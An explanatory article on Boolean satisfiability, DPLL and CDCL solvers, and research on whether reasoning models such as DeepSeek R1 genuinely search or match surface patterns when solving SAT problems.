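# Search or pattern matching: what satisfiability problems reveal about how language models reason

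## Boolean satisfiability, search, and the models being tested

The Boolean satisfiability problem, or SAT, is the problem of deciding whether a set of variables can each be made true or false so that every given condition holds. For example, a school timetable can be written as a SAT problem by making each possible placement ("Ada teaches on Monday") a variable and each of the school's rules a condition. Engineers use programs called SAT solvers to verify hardware and software, and theorists treat SAT as the standard example of a problem that is hard in the worst case. Researchers now also use SAT to test large language models, which power chatbots and generate text one small piece at a time.

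The newer reasoning models write out long working before they answer. On a SAT problem, that text usually looks like a search, in which the model appears to try a value, reach a contradiction, and go back to try another. Researchers disagree about whether the model is really searching. Some think it tries assignments systematically, tracks their consequences, and revises the choices that lead to contradiction. Others think it is matching patterns, producing an answer or search-like text from surface regularities of the problem without tracking what the conditions imply. SAT problems are useful for studying this question because a computer can check the answers and experimenters can control the difficulty.

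### Formulas, witnesses and refutations

A variable is a letter that stands for true or false. A literal is a variable or its negation, so "a" and "not a" are both literals. A clause is a list of literals of which at least one must be true. A CNF formula (for "conjunctive normal form") is a list of clauses that must all hold at once. The format costs nothing in generality, since, as Fichte, Le Berre and colleagues (2023), in *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT*, point out, a standard transformation efficiently turns any formula of propositional logic into CNF without changing whether it is satisfiable. Here is a small example with four variables and five clauses:

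1. (not a or b)
2. (not a or c)
3. (not b or not c)
4. (a or d)
5. (a or not d)

An assignment gives every variable a value. An assignment that satisfies every clause is a witness, and it proves that the formula is satisfiable. Checking a witness takes one pass through the clauses to find a true literal in each, so the work grows only with the length of the formula, no matter how long it took to find the witness.

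To show that a formula is unsatisfiable, one must show that every assignment fails. The number of assignments for n variables is 2ⁿ, which is 16 for the formula above and about 3.8 × 10²² for a formula with 75 variables. A proof that no assignment works is called a refutation. It can rule out many assignments with a single argument, but no known method always produces a short refutation. The difficulty of checking "unsatisfiable" answers caused trouble in the early competitions between solvers. Fichte and colleagues recall that if one solver answered "satisfiable" and another "unsatisfiable", the organizers could test the assignment that the first had returned. If it failed, they knew that the first solver had made an error, but not whether the second was right.

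### How a solver searches

The classical search procedure is DPLL, named after Davis, Putnam, Logemann and Loveland, who developed it around 1960. It first chooses a value for a variable. If this leaves a clause with every literal false except one unassigned literal, the procedure makes that literal true, then checks whether the new assignment forces any others. This step is called unit propagation. If all the literals of a clause are false, there is a conflict, and the procedure backtracks, undoing its latest decision and trying the other value, or going further back if it has already tried both.

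On the five clauses above, a run that begins with a goes like this:

1. Decide: a is true.
2. Propagate: (not a or b) forces b to be true, and (not a or c) forces c to be true.
3. Conflict: both literals of (not b or not c) are now false.
4. Backtrack: erase all three values and set a to false. This satisfies the two clauses that contain "not a".
5. Propagate: (a or d) forces d to be true.
6. Conflict: both literals of (a or not d) are now false. No untried value of a remains, so the formula is unsatisfiable.

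Each of the two conflicts rules out eight assignments, and between them they cover all sixteen.

Changing only "not c" to "c" in the clause (not b or not c) gives a satisfiable formula. Setting a to true still forces b and c to be true, but these values now satisfy every clause, including the altered one (not b or c), whether d is true or false.

The two formulas are a matched pair, meaning that one is satisfiable, the other is unsatisfiable, and they differ by one small edit. They have the same variables and the same number of clauses, so any rule based only on size gives both the same answer and gets exactly one right. So does a model that is biased towards answering "satisfiable" whatever the formula. For this reason, Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026) built an evaluation of language models around such pairs in *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*. The runs of DPLL are also nearly the same. If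 the solver begins by setting a to false, it meets the same conflict over d in both formulas, then backtracks and derives b and c. The answers then differ only because one literal in one clause has a different sign.

Even so, a pair this close can contain a superficial cue. In the altered formula, c never occurs negated, and the full version of DPLL has a "pure literal" rule that sets such a literal to true, since this can do no harm. Setting c to true satisfies two clauses. In the remaining clauses b occurs only unnegated, and once b is set to true, so does a. The rule therefore finds the witness without making a decision. In the original formula, every variable occurs both negated and unnegated, so a program could tell the two formulas apart by looking at signs alone. An experimenter who uses matched pairs has to check whether the edit leaves this kind of cue throughout the set.

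The refutation that the DPLL run found can be written using a single rule, resolution, which infers "B or C" from "B or x" and "C or not x". Resolving (not a or b) with (not b or not c) gives (not a or not c), and resolving that with (not a or c) gives (not a), which corresponds to the branch where a was true. Resolving (a or d) with (a or not d) gives (a), which corresponds to the other branch. Resolving (a) with (not a) gives the empty clause, which has no literals and so cannot be true. Buss and Nordström (2019) explain in *Proof Complexity and SAT Solving* why this rule is enough: it can derive the empty clause from every unsatisfiable formula and from no satisfiable one.

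Modern solvers use conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL), which analyses each conflict, adds a clause forbidding the combination of choices that caused it, and can jump back over decisions that did not contribute to it. Plain DPLL can run into the same conflict again in another part of the search, which the learned clause prevents.

Solvers improved enormously in practice. According to Buss (2021), in *Proof Complexity*, CDCL solvers routinely handle instances with hundreds of thousands or even a million variables. Buss and Nordström say there are also formulas with only a few hundred variables that no solver can handle. The very large instances mostly come from applications such as software verification and are in some sense easy, though theorists lack a good explanation of why solvers do so well on them.

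### Which formulas are hard

The features of a formula that matter most for what follows are the number of literals in each clause and the ratio of clauses to variables.

If every clause has two literals, the problem is called 2-SAT and is easy to solve. A two-literal clause is equivalent to two implications. For example, (not a or b) means that if a is true then b is true, and if b is false then a is false. If we draw an arrow for each implication, the formula is unsatisfiable exactly when arrows lead from some variable to its negation and back again. In the five-clause example, they run from a to b, from b to "not c", from "not c" to "not a", from "not a" to d, and from d back to a. In the altered formula, the path from a goes through b to c and stops there. A computer can run this test in time proportional to the formula's length, so 2-SAT is solvable in polynomial time, meaning that the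 work grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. Both formulas in the matched pair above are 2-SAT formulas, so they are easy in this sense.

With three literals per clause, the problem is 3-SAT, and the method no longer works. If one literal is false, either of the other two can satisfy the clause, so there is no single arrow to follow. Problems with longer clauses can be reduced to 3-SAT. For example, (p or q or r or s) can be split into (p or q or y) and (not y or r or s), where y is a new variable, and the result is satisfiable exactly when the original was.

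3-SAT is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, and "complete" means that every problem in the class can be translated into this one. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives another example of an NP-complete problem, finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Tens of thousands of problems are equivalent in this way. Either all of them have fast algorithms or none does, and which is true is the unsolved P versus NP question.

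NP-completeness concerns the worst case, however, and a 3-SAT formula that one picks without care may be very easy. To get hard ones in quantity, researchers generate formulas at random and control the clause density, the number of clauses divided by the number of variables. At low density almost every random 3-SAT formula is satisfiable, and at high density almost none is. In large formulas the change between the two is abrupt. It comes near a density of 4.27, and the name for it is the phase transition. (Random 2-SAT has one as well, at density 1, although the problem stays easy there.)

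A short calculation shows why this change must occur. A random three-literal clause excludes the one in eight assignments that make all three of its literals false. With n variables and m clauses, the average number of witnesses is therefore 2ⁿ × (7/8)ᵐ. This falls below one when the density passes about 5.19, and well beyond that point hardly any formula can have a witness. The true threshold is lower because a few formulas have a great many witnesses and pull up the average. With 75 variables and 320 clauses, a density of 4.27, the average is around 10,000, although roughly half of such formulas have no witness.

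Solver effort follows an easy-hard-easy pattern. Zhang and colleagues ran MiniSat, a widely used CDCL solver, on random formulas with 75 variables and found that the median number of decisions peaked near the threshold and fell again beyond it. When there are few clauses, most choices are harmless and the solver soon finds a witness. When there are many, each choice triggers extensive propagation and contradictions appear early. Near the threshold, witnesses are rare or absent, and a bad choice may become apparent only after many more choices. The solver's rules of thumb therefore stop helping and it has to fall back on exhaustive search, as Hazra, Venturato and colleagues (2025) explain in *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?*

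Far from the threshold, a model can answer correctly by counting the clauses without reading them. Hazra and colleagues suspected some models of doing something similar by treating a long input as a sign of unsatisfiability. Near the threshold, the count is almost no help, so models' behavior there has become a central piece of evidence. The formulas Hazra and colleagues used had at most ten variables, and therefore at most 1,024 assignments, so even the "hard" ones were hard only compared with others of the same size. The transition is also less sharp in small formulas.

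### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Older papers on SAT and language models often assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which is now known to be false. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced it in 1999 as the conjecture that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) time in the worst case, for some fixed c greater than zero. A stronger version, SETH, was the conjecture that for clauses of k literals, the constant c approaches 1 as k grows. In 2019 Buss and Nordström could still report that many theoreticians tended to believe SETH. The best algorithms gave no reason to doubt ETH. As late as August 2026, the fastest known algorithm for 3-SAT took about 1.307^n time, or 2^(0.386n), according to the open-problem entry *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)*.

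In October 2026 AI systems refuted both hypotheses. Fortnow describes the result in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). OpenAI's algorithm decides whether a formula with n variables and m clauses of at most k literals is satisfiable, for any fixed k, and can count the witnesses as well. Its running time is at most some fixed power of n + m, multiplied by 2 to the power E(n), where

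$$E(n) = O\left(\frac{n \log\log n}{\sqrt{\log n}}\right).$$

An internal Claude model had independently found a similar algorithm. According to the provenance statement in Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), the model produced the core of the algorithm on October 16, using 14 million output tokens and no human input. Both companies also produced proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Within days, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs.

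3-SAT has a subexponential algorithm, one whose exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n. If one ignores the hidden constant and takes logarithms to base 2, the factor that multiplies n in the exponent is log log n divided by the square root of log n, which falls to one half only when n reaches 2²⁵⁶. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from the parameters of OpenAI's paper that the version attaining the stated bound does no better than trying all assignments until there are at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. On any input that fits into a computer's memory, the algorithm is therefore exhaustive search. Researchers have discussed whether some variant could help with SAT in practice, and Fortnow writes in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that it "will never beat" CDCL.

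The refutation leaves P versus NP open. A polynomial algorithm would need an exponent that grows only like the logarithm of n, and the new exponent grows much faster. The result also does not carry over to all of NP. For instance, the best algorithms for the travelling salesman problem are no faster than before, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables. Fortnow still believes that P and NP differ, and does not expect a proof "by man or machine" in his lifetime.

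The lower bounds for resolution are also untouched, and they are more useful here. They are theorems about how long proofs in one particular system must be, and they do not depend on a conjecture about all possible algorithms. The oldest concerns the pigeonhole principle, which says that n + 1 pigeons cannot sit in n holes with one pigeon to a hole. The claim that they can, written as clauses, is an unsatisfiable formula. Haken proved in 1985 that every resolution refutation of this formula has length exponential in n (Beyersdorff, *Proof Complexity*). The bound limits DPLL and CDCL because a solver that correctly reports "unsatisfiable" has in effect found a resolution refutation, so its run cannot be shorter than the shortest one. (Buss says "mostly", since some solvers add stronger rules of inference.) The same limit applies to any text that spells out a DPLL run in full, whether a person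 or a language model writes it, so these formulas are a natural further test for models.

There is no comparable limit for satisfiable formulas. Buss and Nordström remark that it is very hard to rule out a solver that happens to "zoom in on a satisfying assignment right away". A lucky guess is always possible, and a satisfying assignment proves the formula satisfiable however the solver found it.

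### Reasoning models, traces and tools

A large language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on all the text before it. Developers turn such a model into a reasoning model through further training, usually reinforcement learning that rewards outputs ending in a correct answer. The model learns to write out long working before it answers, which improves its answers on hard problems. A trace is the text of the steps that a model or solver produces on the way to its answer.

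An early and much studied example is DeepSeek R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. Hazra and colleagues chose it partly because they could inspect its traces, while most competitors hid theirs. They posed each problem in one of two forms. In the first, the model received the clauses as lists of numbers, with a minus sign for negation, so the five-clause formula above would be written [-1, 2], [-1, 3], [-2, -3], [1, 4], [1, -4]. In the second, each clause became a diner with likes and dislikes, and the model had to choose which dishes to order so that every diner was content with at least one choice. They also distinguished between asking only for a yes or no and asking for a witness. Asking for a witness is more demanding, because random yes-or-no guesses on a balanced set are right half the time.

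One published R1 trace begins by looking for clauses with a single literal and finds none. It then looks for pure literals and counts how often each variable occurs. Next, it guesses a value and follows the consequences from clause to clause, until one clause requires variable 1 to be true and another requires it to be false. R1 then writes that it needs to backtrack, and returns to an earlier choice. All of these steps are familiar from DPLL. The trace also contains slips, such as treating a variable as set after backtracking had unset it, and it wrongly concludes that the formula is unsatisfiable when a satisfying assignment exists.

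A solver cannot make that kind of slip unless its code has a bug, because it stores the current values in memory and its program determines what may follow. Nothing outside a language model enforces the rules. The model may write a line such as "so 3 must be true" because the clauses imply it, or because similar lines usually come next in texts of this sort. The line looks the same in both cases, so a trace that resembles DPLL does not settle whether the model is searching or matching patterns.

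The dispute concerns models that work without tools. Many current systems can write a program, run it and read the output, so they can hand the search to a solver. Sun and Meel (2026), in *SAT-RL*, trained models to do this on SATBench, a collection of logic puzzles generated from CNF formulas. The model reads the puzzle, writes code that states the constraints for a solver such as Z3, and receives the result. Part of the training reward depended on whether those constraints were logically equivalent to the formula behind the puzzle. The accuracy of Qwen3.5-9B, a fairly small model, rose from 14.1% to 97.2%, though the starting figure is low partly because, before this training, fewer than a fifth of the model's responses were in a format the grader could read.

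The 97.2% mainly measures translation. The model has to turn a story into clauses, which takes real skill, and 94.0% of its encodings were equivalent to the original formula. CDCL or a related algorithm then does the searching, so the score doesn't show whether the model could have done the search itself. This doesn't matter to users who just want correct answers, and Hazra and colleagues recommend calling a solver whenever one needs a guarantee that the search is complete. But a score on a SAT benchmark bears on the dispute only if the model could not call a solver or run its own code.

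## The case that reasoning models have learned to search

Hazra and colleagues tested models without a solver and concluded that DeepSeek R1 had apparently learned the logic behind search, "not just the style". They called this a step change in language models' reasoning.

The same four researchers had recently reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Can Large Language Models Reason?* (Hazra, Venturato and colleagues, 2024), where they ran much the same test on GPT-4 Turbo and five other models of the time. GPT-4 did fairly well on easy formulas, but its accuracy fell to about 10% near the phase transition. They attributed its successes to statistical features of the easy formulas, judged language models "incapable of performing true reasoning", and doubted that larger models would do much better on the hard ones. Most models in the 2025 tests still fitted that description, but R1 did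 not.

### The experiment

The researchers generated random 3-SAT formulas with up to ten variables and 110 clauses, at densities from 1 to 11, and used about 5,000 of them in the tests. MiniSAT labelled each formula satisfiable or unsatisfiable, and another program counted its satisfying assignments. In the food-ordering version, a diner who likes nachos and ratatouille and dislikes pie stands for the clause (nachos or ratatouille or not pie). The model had to return one list of dishes to order and one of dishes to leave out, or two empty lists if no order would please everyone. In the raw-clause version, it had to return a value for each variable or an empty answer.

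On a satisfiable formula, the model has to produce a satisfying assignment, which is then checked, but on an unsatisfiable one, an empty answer earns full marks without any refutation. A model that gives up on every long input therefore does well at high densities. Some responses came close to giving up in this way. One described DPLL, called solving the problem by hand impractical, and returned an empty answer.

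Hazra and colleagues compared R1 with GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3. They left out systems in which an outside program builds the search tree and uses the model only for suggestions, because there the program does the backtracking. They also left out reasoning models with hidden traces, since they could not rule out that those models relied on such a program. R1 writes one token after another, so any backtracking must be its own. Pan, Ganesh and colleagues (2025) proved in *Can Transformers Reason Logically?* that a transformer, the type of network behind these models, can in principle decide 3-SAT by backtracking in its written steps.

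### R1's accuracy

The other models' accuracy fell to about 10% in the hard region, the range of densities at which a random formula may or may not be satisfiable. Putting three worked examples in the prompt did not help them there. R1 also did worse in the hard region than elsewhere, but it was still more accurate there than the other models were in the easy regions. In the April 2025 preprint, Hazra and colleagues reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro, another reasoning model, also outperformed the models that do not write long traces.

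They then sorted the satisfiable formulas by the share of all assignments that satisfy them. A model that guessed assignments at random and checked each one would find a satisfying assignment within twenty guesses 88% of the time if one assignment in ten worked, but only 18% of the time if one in a hundred did. The other models' accuracy also fell as the share shrank, in both the easy and hard regions. R1's accuracy stayed about level, as a solver's would. R1 was therefore probably not relying on lucky guesses, and this result supports the search view better than any other accuracy result. But it does not show that R1 uses DPLL in particular, because on formulas this small a model could also do well by starting from some assignment and changing one variable at a time to repair the violated clauses.

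Results from the yes-or-no version of the test fit the search view less well. R1 usually recognized satisfiable formulas, and it was better than the other models at recognizing unsatisfiable ones. Yet in the hard region it often failed to produce a satisfying assignment when one existed. A DPLL solver answers "satisfiable" only after finding an assignment that satisfies every clause, so it can always produce one. R1 was asked for a yes-or-no answer and for an assignment in separate runs, so the comparison is indirect, but some of its correct "satisfiable" answers probably did not come from a completed search.

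R1 was nearly perfect on two easier kinds of formula, 2-SAT and Horn-SAT. On 2-SAT, the other models' accuracy dipped near the threshold at density 1, but R1's did not. In Horn-SAT, each clause has at most one unnegated literal. For example, the clause (not p or not q or r) amounts to the rule "if p and q, then r". A solver makes true whatever the single-literal clauses require, applies the rules until nothing new follows, and sets the remaining variables to false. If no conflict has appeared, the resulting assignment satisfies the formula.

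About 84% of the formulas in each of these two sets were unsatisfiable, so a model that always answered "unsatisfiable" would score well, though not as well as R1. R1's scores establish that it can carry out unit propagation reliably, but they are much weaker evidence that it can backtrack. Horn-SAT requires no guesses, and in 2-SAT a guess that propagates without a conflict is always safe to keep, so a solver never has to go back to an earlier decision. R1 still struggled with 3-SAT, where a solver does have to go back.

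All these formulas are tiny by a solver's standards, and two-fifths of the 3-SAT formulas in the study had six variables or fewer, which allows at most 64 assignments. R1 could write up to 32,000 tokens before its answer, or 500 for each of 64 assignments, which is probably enough to check them one by one. A ten-variable formula has 1,024 assignments, which leaves about 31 tokens for each, too few to go through some forty clauses. To refute such a formula in writing, R1 would have to eliminate many assignments at a time, as DPLL does. But Hazra and colleagues plotted accuracy against density, not number of variables, so their curves combine formulas that R1 could have enumerated with formulas that it could not.

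Newer models have solved harder problems. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that on SAT problems of graded difficulty, most models failed from Level 3 onward, but GPT-5 Pro kept a perfect pass rate up to Level 6.

Another part of the case is that R1's output grew with the length of the input, roughly as a polynomial, whereas the other models wrote about the same amount whatever the input. The other models had lower token limits, between 8,000 and 16,000, but these probably didn't hold them back, since their output hardly grew. In the preprint, Hazra and colleagues added that R1 wrote more on harder problems. But in their plot, R1's token count rose with density and stayed high beyond the threshold, where a solver's work falls off. They explain that R1 tries several strategies before it accepts that a formula is unsatisfiable.

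Denser formulas are also longer, so this plot cannot separate the effect of difficulty from that of length. Later studies of token use took up this problem. In the 2024 tests, GPT-4 had already written more in the hard region without solving more formulas there. Longer output is consistent with search, but a model can also produce it without searching successfully.

### Search steps and errors in R1's traces

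The traces provide more direct evidence. Hazra and colleagues annotated them by hand, matching R1's steps to those of known algorithms, and found most of DPLL's techniques. R1 looked for single-literal clauses and pure literals. It also chose variables that occurred often, which resembles a solver heuristic that prefers variables occurring often in the shortest clauses. Sometimes it looked ahead, listing the clauses that a value would satisfy and those that would then force another assignment. It propagated the consequences of its choices, and when it met a contradiction, it worked out which choice to revise. The annotators call some of these steps backjumping, the name for CDCL's jumps back over irrelevant decisions.

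GPT-4o did much less. On one formula it went through the clauses in order, giving each new variable a value that satisfied the clause. When it reached a clause that its earlier assignments had made false, it labeled the formula unsatisfiable without undoing any of them.

R1 also got this formula of ten variables and 30 clauses wrong, in the trace described earlier, but it backtracked correctly at one point. It had set variable 10 to false, 7 to true and 9 to false, and then 5 and 4 to true. It tried setting 6 to true and found that variable 1 would have to be both true and false. Setting 6 to false led to the same contradiction, so R1 went back and gave up on 5 being true. No satisfying assignment agrees with the first three choices and also makes 5 true.

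R1 then set 5 to false. Since 9 is false as well, the clause [9, -4, 5] forces 4 to be false. R1 next considered the clause [-10, 5, 4], which is already true because 10 is false. R1 overlooked this, wrote that 5 must be true, and abandoned the branch. That branch contains six witnesses, the simplest of which makes 7 true and every other variable false. R1 went on to try 10 as true, left parts of the tree unexplored, and concluded that the formula was unsatisfiable.

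This trace is better evidence for search than its wrong answer suggests. The formula was random and new, and R1 correctly ruled out a whole branch by following the clauses. It is hard to see how a model could do that just by imitating the usual wording of such texts. R1 then missed the solution because it misread one clause.

The trace also contains the error of keeping a value after undoing the choice that led to it. When R1 went back to change 6, it should have erased the value of 3, which it had set afterwards. Instead it still treated 3 as true and used this to derive that 2 is false. Here the error did no harm, since two clauses force 2 to be false anyway once 7 is true. In general it can ruin a search, as a faulty run on the five-clause formula from the previous section shows:

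1. Decide: a is true.
2. Propagate: (not a or b) forces b to be true, and (not a or c) forces c to be true.
3. Conflict: both literals of (not b or not c) are false.
4. Backtrack, wrongly: set a to false but leave b and c true.
5. Conflict: both literals of (not b or not c) are still false. Report that the formula is unsatisfiable.

A correct run erases b and c together with a, then finds a separate contradiction over d. The faulty run never reaches d, and its answer is right only by accident. If we delete the last clause, (a or not d), the formula is satisfied by making d true and the other variables false. The faulty run never used that clause, so it stays the same, and its answer is now wrong.

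Hazra and colleagues also report that R1 often stopped before exploring the whole tree and sometimes skipped a clause, for example considering only 47 of 48. These errors can make R1 miss a witness or accept an assignment that fails. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a study of R1's traces on a wide range of tasks, notes that R1 returns to claims it has already examined, and that it is unclear what determines how many lines of reasoning R1 tries.

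*SATQuest* (2025) found more basic mistakes in the traces of R1 and a second reasoning model, QwQ-32B. Its case studies show the models misreading the "or" in a clause or confusing a variable with its negation. In one of them, R1 had set 6 to false and took the clause [-2, -9, 6] to mean that 2 and 9 must both be false, when only one of them needs to be. A model that makes this mistake is still working with the clauses, but its search is no longer reliable.

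It is uncertain how typical this behaviour is. Hazra and colleagues analysed the traces qualitatively. They printed two annotated examples from R1, both failures, and did not report how often each behaviour or error occurred. *The Tell-Tale Trace* (2026) made a more systematic comparison, measuring how much of each trace from Llama and OLMo models went into different kinds of step. When these models wrongly called a formula satisfiable, their traces contained less search for contradictions and more checking of individual assignments. A similar measurement for R1 would show whether it usually searches as carefully as it did in the first half of the printed trace.

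The second printed example is a food puzzle with seven dishes and 35 diners that has no solution. R1's work was less orderly here. It mixed tree search with changes to single dishes, and it did not rewrite the preferences as clauses, which it might have handled better. It eventually gave a solution, but its final check counted Tara and Kavi as satisfied because naan was off the menu, although both like naan. Hazra and colleagues concluded that R1's reasoning is still closely tied to familiar input formats.

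The researchers also use the puzzle to answer the objection that R1 had seen SAT problems in training. They think it probably had, because all the models immediately used terms such as "DPLL" and "backtracking" when given raw clauses. But the formulas came from the researchers' own unpublished generator, so R1 could not have memorized the answers, and training text is very unlikely to contain SAT problems written as menus. Even with this unfamiliar wording, R1 was clearly more accurate than the other models, though it only partly followed the orderly procedure that is supposed to explain its advantage.

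### Reinforcement learning as the explanation

Hazra and colleagues suggest that R1's ability comes from reinforcement learning. A model that learns only to predict the next token of existing text can do well by writing "we need to backtrack" where that phrase usually appears, whether or not there is a contradiction. They suspect that such training, even on longer traces, would teach mostly statistical patterns. Reinforcement learning instead rewards the outcome. A trace that loses track of the clauses will more often end in a wrong answer and get no reward, so training favors traces with correct steps.

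Their evidence is the gap in accuracy between R1 and V3, which they call R1's base model. Both have 671 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), so size cannot explain the gap. But according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the developer's own paper, R1 was trained from DeepSeek-V3-Base, and DeepSeek-V3 is a version of that model with further training to follow instructions.

That further training makes the comparison harder to interpret. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), it included reinforcement learning and distillation, in which V3 learned from the reasoning of a model in the R1 series. The developers wanted V3 to pick up R1's "verification and reflection patterns" while they kept control over the length of its answers. So both models had some reinforcement learning and some exposure to R1-style reasoning, but they differed in how they were rewarded and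 how long their answers could be. The gap in accuracy could come from either or both of these differences.

A cleaner comparison would be between V3-Base and R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained from V3-Base by reinforcement learning, without first training it on worked examples. Hazra and colleagues did not do this, but in their preprint they tested smaller Qwen models that had learned only by imitating R1's output. Accuracy generally rose with model size, from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. This suggests that imitation can pass on at least some of the ability, though it does not show how much.

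*SATURN* (2025) takes two such imitation-trained models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and adds reinforcement learning on SAT problems. Each model's accuracy and traces can then be compared before and after this added training.

DeepSeek itself gives reinforcement learning a more limited role. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, V3-Base had already seen a great deal of worked reasoning in its training text and could generate plausible solution attempts, and reinforcement learning then picked out and strengthened the good ones. On this account, R1 first learned the steps of a search by imitating text, then learned from the reward which steps to use and when.

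## The case that models match patterns instead

A sceptic can accept that a model learned the steps of a search by imitating text but still doubt that it searches, because it could imitate those steps well without keeping track of the clauses. The model may answer from features of the problem, such as its length, so that its written working makes little difference. Or training may teach it to write text that looks like reasoning, and this may raise its scores for reasons unrelated to the text's content. The evidence for the first possibility comes mainly from models that write little or no working, while critics of reasoning models such as R1 usually mean the second.

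### Answering from features of the problem

The classic experiment, reported in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022), predates reasoning models. This group, which is not the one that built the matched pairs, trained BERT on puzzles called SimpleLogic. BERT is an early transformer that classifies a text in a single pass, without writing any steps. Each puzzle lists some facts ("Alice is smart") and some rules ("If smart and cautious, sad"), and the model has to predict whether a further statement about Alice follows. The puzzles use 5 to 30 adjectives and need at most six steps of reasoning. Like the Horn-SAT formulas that R1 solved, they require no search.

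The researchers first proved that BERT has the capacity to solve these puzzles. They set its parameters by hand so that the first layer parses the text and each later layer applies the rules once. This version solved every puzzle of up to ten steps. They then trained an ordinary BERT on examples generated in two ways. In the rule-first method, they drew facts and rules at random and worked out which adjectives followed. In the label-first method, they decided at random which adjectives would hold and then drew facts and rules to fit. Both methods can produce every puzzle in the class.

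BERT scored at least 95.5% at every depth when the test puzzles came from the same generator as the training puzzles. When they came from the other generator, its accuracy often fell sharply. The model trained on rule-first puzzles got only 57.3% of the six-step label-first puzzles right, and the model trained on label-first puzzles got 53.0% of the two-step rule-first ones. Training on both kinds restored near-perfect scores on both, but six-step accuracy fell to 55.2% on puzzles from a slightly altered label-first generator that made alternative proofs more common. The rules of logic are the same in all these sets, so Zhang and colleagues concluded that BERT had not learned them. That conclusion is less clear for short proofs, since the model trained on rule-first puzzles still got over 99% of the label-first puzzles right up to two steps.

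The model had learned to rely partly on the number of rules. Adding a rule can never make a provable statement unprovable, so puzzles with more rules are more likely to have the answer "yes". In the rule-first set, 49.9% of the puzzles with 38 rules had that answer, compared with 92.7% of those with 80. The researchers built a balanced set in which the number of rules, up to 80, did not help predict the answer. On this set, the original model's accuracy on six-step puzzles fell from 95.5% to 88.3%. A model trained on the balanced set scored 68.1% on six-step label-first puzzles, compared with 57.3% for the original model. That is still poor, so the rule count was only part of the problem.

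Removing such features from a dataset requires generating many more puzzles, because balancing a feature means throwing away puzzles with the more common answer. If a fraction q of the puzzles with some feature have the rarer answer, keeping the set's size and mix takes about 1/(2q) times as many puzzles. Among rule-first puzzles with 15 facts, 90.8% have the answer "yes", so the factor is about 5.5. If the average rule length also falls in a certain narrow range, the share is 97.5% and the factor is 20. With exactly 58 rules as well, the share is 99.1% and the factor is 55.6, for that single combination of values. Even balancing the rule count alone, up to 110 rules, would have taken some 56 million puzzles. Experimenters also can balance only the features they have thought of.

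### The number of clauses as a cue

In SAT, the number of clauses is a similar cue, but it works in the opposite direction because adding a clause can only remove witnesses. A random 3-SAT formula with ten variables has on average about 71 witnesses at 20 clauses, 3.3 at 43 and 0.02 at 80, by the calculation in the first section, 2ⁿ × (7/8)ᵐ.

Every satisfiable formula has at least one witness, so the share of satisfiable formulas cannot exceed the average number of witnesses. At 80 clauses, a model that answers "unsatisfiable" without reading the clauses is therefore right at least 97% of the time. At 20 clauses the average alone proves less, because a few formulas could account for most of the witnesses. But the 3-SAT data of Hazra and colleagues contained no unsatisfiable formula with a density below 2.6. At 43 clauses the average is 3.3, but some formulas could have a dozen witnesses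 and others none, so the average is a much poorer guide to the answer.

More than a third of the densities used for the ten-variable formulas were at most 2.5 or at least 7, where a model could do very well just by counting. Counting is not enough at low density when the task is to return a witness, but guessing can help a lot. With 71 witnesses among 1,024 assignments, about one random guess in fourteen succeeds, and a model can improve its odds by giving each variable the value that satisfies more of its clauses.

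It is harder to show that models use this cue. Hazra and colleagues noticed that as formulas grew, models were more inclined to offer only an outline of a solution, and that some, when pressed, called a formula unsatisfiable because it was so complex. The fall in accuracy near the threshold is consistent with both explanations. The clause count stops predicting satisfiability there, but formulas there also need the most search, so a model that searched carefully but stopped too early would show the same fall. Some models are also biased towards "satisfiable" rather than "unsatisfiable", as tests described later show. R1's failure to find witnesses for formulas of a kind it usually recognized as satisfiable is more suggestive of pattern matching, although near the threshold it would have needed a better cue than the clause count.

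Wording can also serve as a cue, and the evidence for this does come from reasoning models. *From Harm to Help* (2025) reports that when the prompt contains a worked example that shares many words with the question, the model often treats the two as equivalent and copies steps across. In one case, both mentioned the digits 1 to 8. The example split the digits into two groups that each summed to around 18, in order to make two four-digit numbers as close as possible. The question was about divisibility by 22, but the model reused the sum from the example and concluded that the digits in odd and even positions must each sum to 18.

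This example is weaker evidence against the model than it was meant to be, because the step the model copied is correct. If the number uses each digit once, as those sums imply, the two sums must be equal for it to be divisible by 11. The digits total 36, so the difference between the sums is even. It also cannot exceed 16, so it can be a multiple of 11 only if it is zero. The model gave no argument for this step, and it overlooked that the last digit must be even. Such a case is difficult for both sides because checking the step alone would not show where it came from.

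### The Clever Hans failure

Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof, but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues to stop. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) used the horse's name for a failure in how language models learn. During ordinary training, the model sees the correct answer up to some token and predicts the next one. If the earlier part of the answer makes the later part easy to predict, the model can learn to continue answers without learning how to begin them.

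Their test uses a star-shaped graph, with several arms leading out from a central node. The prompt lists the edges in random order and names a goal at the end of one arm, and the model has to write out the path from the center to the goal. Every step after the first is trivial, because the model only has to find the one edge leading outward from the node it has just seen and copy the other end. Only the first step requires knowing which arm leads to the goal. That is also easy to work out by tracing the path back from the goal, but the model has to do so before it writes anything.

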